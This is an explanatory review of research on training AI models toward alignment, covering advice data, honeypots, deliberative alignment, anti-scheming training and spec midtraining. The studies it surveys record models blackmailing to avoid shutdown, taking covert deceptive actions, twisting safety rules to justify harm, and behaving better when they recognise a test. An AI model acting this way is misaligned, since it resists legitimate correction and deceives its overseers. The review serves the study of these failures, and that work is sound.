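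Three million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with the improved honeypot data took about 85 million tokens, 28 times as many. That ratio may overstate the advantage of the advice data, because honeypot transcripts can contain a lot of background material that the model may learn little from. Even so, the result is surprising, because the advice conversations contained no tools, no threat of shutdown and nothing for the assistant to gain by misbehaving.

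The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour than the honeypots. Training on honeypots had reduced misalignment on the honeypots themselves but not on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. This is the study's best evidence that training on advice generalised, though it comes from an older version of the audit.

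Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### Are the reasons doing the work?

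Claude wrote most of the advice data. It first drafted a dilemma based on part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. After improving the draft, Claude was told to follow the constitution and wrote a response. Finally, it was given the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

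Leaving out the step that improved the dilemmas raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, not far below the untrained model's 22%. The advice format and responses written under a general instruction to follow the constitution evidently reduced misalignment very little on their own.

The rewrite's effect is large but hard to interpret, because the rewrite could have changed the recommendation, tone, length and attention to detail as well as the explanation. Comparing the data with and without it therefore compares better responses with worse ones, and explanations are only one possible reason they were better. A cleaner experiment would remove the reasons while keeping the advice and its quality the same, and would also include a version with full explanations for mediocre advice. The honeypot experiment comes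 closer because the assistant's decision is the same in both sets, but its instructions also encouraged openness and respect for rules.

In OpenAI's work on beneficial traits, rewarding the traits worked without explaining them. Rewarding helpfulness failed, which counts against the idea that any training towards better responses would work. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that rewarding the traits made the model harder to corrupt. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. However, some of the criteria for a good response may also have rewarded explanation, since the traits included openness about uncertainty.

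Other changes that added no explanations also helped Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to chat exercises used in reinforcement learning, misbehaviour on the honeypots fell faster. They also report that training was more effective when well-behaved responses followed a system prompt telling the model to be ruthless. Variety and difficulty in the training data evidently matter too. The study gives good grounds for preferring thoughtful responses to merely correct ones, but it does not show that the reasons in them caused the improvement.

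### Training the chain of thought on written rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches reasons more directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, has the model respond to requests, and filters the responses. It then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining responses, including chains of thought that refer to the rules. The model has to learn the rules and how to apply them because the prompt will no longer include them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that has access to the rules.

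Here the chain of thought is a training target, unlike in Anthropic's advice data, so we would expect the model to write its reasoning differently. That change is little evidence of whether the reasoning controls the answer. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards and at answering harmless requests, but the two models differ in many other ways, including whether they reason before answering. When Ri and colleagues later applied several kinds of safety-reasoning training to open models, the models usually refused more harmless requests.

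OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a more demanding test, in which versions of o3 and o4-mini were trained to reason about a short set of rules against deception, such as taking no covert actions and reporting violations. A covert action means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The tests used more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

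The models also quoted the rules in their chains of thought in settings that the training had not covered, which is evidence that the training generalised more widely and changed their written reasoning. But on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The smaller effect in ordinary use is a reason for caution, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

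The trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, which probably contributed to the drop in covert behaviour. When OpenAI edited the chains of thought to remove reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour increased, and when it added such reasoning, covert behaviour decreased. The written reasoning therefore affected what the models did, but the experiment showed this only for reasoning about being tested. Deleting the quoted rules in the same way would show whether they have an effect of their own. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the summary from OpenAI's partner Apollo Research, also reports that the training reduces covert behaviour without eliminating it.

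### One set of answers, two sets of values

Developers can also explain the values to a model before training it on any answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) take a pretrained model and train it on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, which describes how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tune it on example conversations as usual.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that recommend the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justifies them by the value of affordable and accessible things, and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers midtrained one Llama model with eight billion weights on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to favor cheaper items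 in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The same kind of reasoning used for emergent misalignment shows why identical answers can have different effects. Suppose that a model's answers could come from value $A$ or value $B$. After $n$ examples with requests $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

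If both values predict the same cheese, every fraction in the product is 1, so no number of cheese conversations can change the odds between the two values. Midtraining changes the starting odds instead.

The result is strong evidence that explanations can determine how a model generalises from its answers. It does not show that the model now prefers cream cheese because it is cheap. The documents may have taught the model to associate these tastes in cheese with an assistant that also likes affordable things, and the fine-tuning may then have led it to adopt that whole character. Either mechanism would produce the same choices about art and transport.

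Li and colleagues then tested models in email scenarios like Anthropic's, in which a model learns that it may be replaced. Their spec explains why fear of termination can distort judgement, why good ends are a poor excuse for harmful means when a model knows so little, and how ideas from Buddhism might help it accept impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single exchanges without tools. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, which trained on the chains of thought but had no midtraining, misalignment was 48% and 14%, respectively.

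That baseline copies only the supervised stage of OpenAI's method and leaves out the reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that midtraining beats the full method. The difference also narrowed as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At the upper end, training Qwen3-32B on chains of thought alone did about as well as midtraining plus fine-tuning, but both were close to zero misalignment, so the test could not show which was better. At smaller data sizes, midtraining achieved similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples, though this does not count the 41 million tokens used for midtraining.

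Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on answers alone also did better than fine-tuning on chains of thought without midtraining. If this result holds up, a developer could improve a model's behavior without training its chain of thought, which would avoid one source of pressure to make the reasoning in it look good.

### Explanations or more rules?

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules, using the same amount of training for each. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one expanded them into many subrules, with about as much text as the explanations. Both longer specs lowered misalignment compared with the bare rules, so explanations were not the only way to improve behaviour.

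The advantage of teaching reasons was clearer in the models' written reasoning. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule so that it appeared to justify a harmful action, which the researchers call policy misuse.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

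A model that has read why a rule exists may be less able to twist it, as advocates of explained values would predict. However, the fine-tuning data in this comparison included chains of thought consistent with each spec, so the models trained on explained values probably had better examples of how to write about rules. Imitating those examples could explain why these models misused policy less in their own chains of thought.

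### When a few examples point the other way

This approach proved fragile in its main independent test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter based on loosely egalitarian rules or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

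When the motives later conflicted, the midtraining determined which one the model followed, as in the cheese experiment. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after charter midtraining and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after profit midtraining. The charter model kept to its rules even as the permitted crew became more expensive. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite about 190 million tokens of midtraining.

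The formula above makes this result less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so they are not evidence for either. Suppose the odds begin at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter and each conflicting example is twice as likely under the profit motive. Four such examples would shift the odds to 16 to 9 in favour of profit, and the training data contained 164. A learner that infers its motive from its own past decisions should therefore come to favour the profit motive. This is still a practical problem for developers, because real training data are likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong thing.

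The two charter-midtrained models, one with the conflicting examples and one without, knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates in conversation, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change. Their stated values were a poor guide to their decisions, as with the misaligned models that described themselves as aligned.

The effect of charter midtraining also extended only partly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air complied with two such rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents, while a Gemma model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions. Some of what looks like understanding a rule may therefore be imitation of examples from midtraining. These experiments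 mostly used one training run per condition and an artificial task. Companies may also have better midtraining methods than the public ones.

Later reinforcement learning can also erode the effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on a model similar to o4-mini that was midtrained on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems behaving well. The documents included the systems' reasons for rejecting the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model did no better on agentic tests than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, or even than one midtrained on stories of AI systems behaving badly.

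Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of admirable AI characters, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning in a separate test with a smaller Claude model. But Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning exercises aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI used mathematics, code and similar tasks with no safety training. The documents also differed. The benefit may survive when later rewards support it and fade when they are unrelated to it, though nobody has tested both kinds of reward on the same midtrained model.

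### Do these models act for the right reasons?

OpenAI and Li et al. both use the phrase "right reasons" to describe an aim. A model would meet this aim only if it behaved well because of the considerations it was taught. Most of the evidence above concerns behaviour, so it cannot show whether a model acts on those considerations or merely behaves well and recites them.

A model's written reasoning is slightly more direct evidence of how it reasons than its behaviour alone. Kutasov and colleagues published excerpts from the blackmail test. A model that blackmails tends to write that this is an ethical grey area and continue because shutdown would end its mission. After the advice training, the model lists its options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision. The excerpts don't show how common this change is, and the training responses had given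 the model examples of this way of writing. The researchers also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself, so the model had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the charter midtraining and then trained it with reinforcement learning to think before choosing. In its chain of thought, the model often used charter rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the rules required. The model may have forgotten some of the rules or may have ignored them.

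Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor the midtraining study by Li and colleagues examines the network's internals for the reasons it taught. Anthropic's checks on its released models provide some evidence about hidden computation. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influenced some of its good behaviour, even when it did not mention being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the features involved in this recognition were active on the blackmail emails, and suppressing them sometimes increased misbehaviour. With that recognition suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explains at most part of its improvement.

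Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, quotes Haiku 4.5's system card as saying that Anthropic withheld full results on the blackmail suite because the model so often recognised the tests. The honeypot training may have contributed to this recognition, though neither finding establishes that it did.

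In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared the features active early in post-training with those active in the finished model. Features for narrative storytelling had become more active on all three kinds of honeypot, and features for harmful content had become less active on two of them. The company suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as low-stakes stories, but calls the significance unclear. Kutasov and colleagues had given a similar explanation for Claude 4's blackmail, arguing that the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction do. If both are right, the newer model may still read the prompt as a story but has learned that the AI in it behaves well. That would be a real change in hidden computation, but one closer to the persona features behind emergent misalignment than to weighing an ethical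 argument.

Models trained on safety reasoning may also keep some of their old dispositions. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to imitate the safety reasoning of larger ones and compared each with its own earlier version. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, its activations at the end of the response were more similar to the earlier version's than when it gave a safe one. The unsafe responses still contained reasoning in the new style, so adopting the form of safety reasoning had not removed the behaviour. The researchers then generated eight responses to each request and picked the one whose activations differed most from the earlier version's. This cut successful attacks by roughly 30% on average, and the approach also worked after reinforcement learning. But a safe refusal would naturally differ from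 what the earlier version wrote, so the similarity in activations is weak evidence that old computation caused the unsafe answers.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to look at activations when judging what a model has learned from a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, they trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured how each affected behaviour on 66. Before training, they tried to predict which values would spread to which others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05, while similarity between the activations of a model applying those values reached 0.45. The best attainable score was about 0.89, so much of the spread remains unexplained. They did not compare models taught reasons with models taught only answers, but their method could be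 used to do so. Their result suggests that a well-argued description of a value is a poor guide to what training on it will change.
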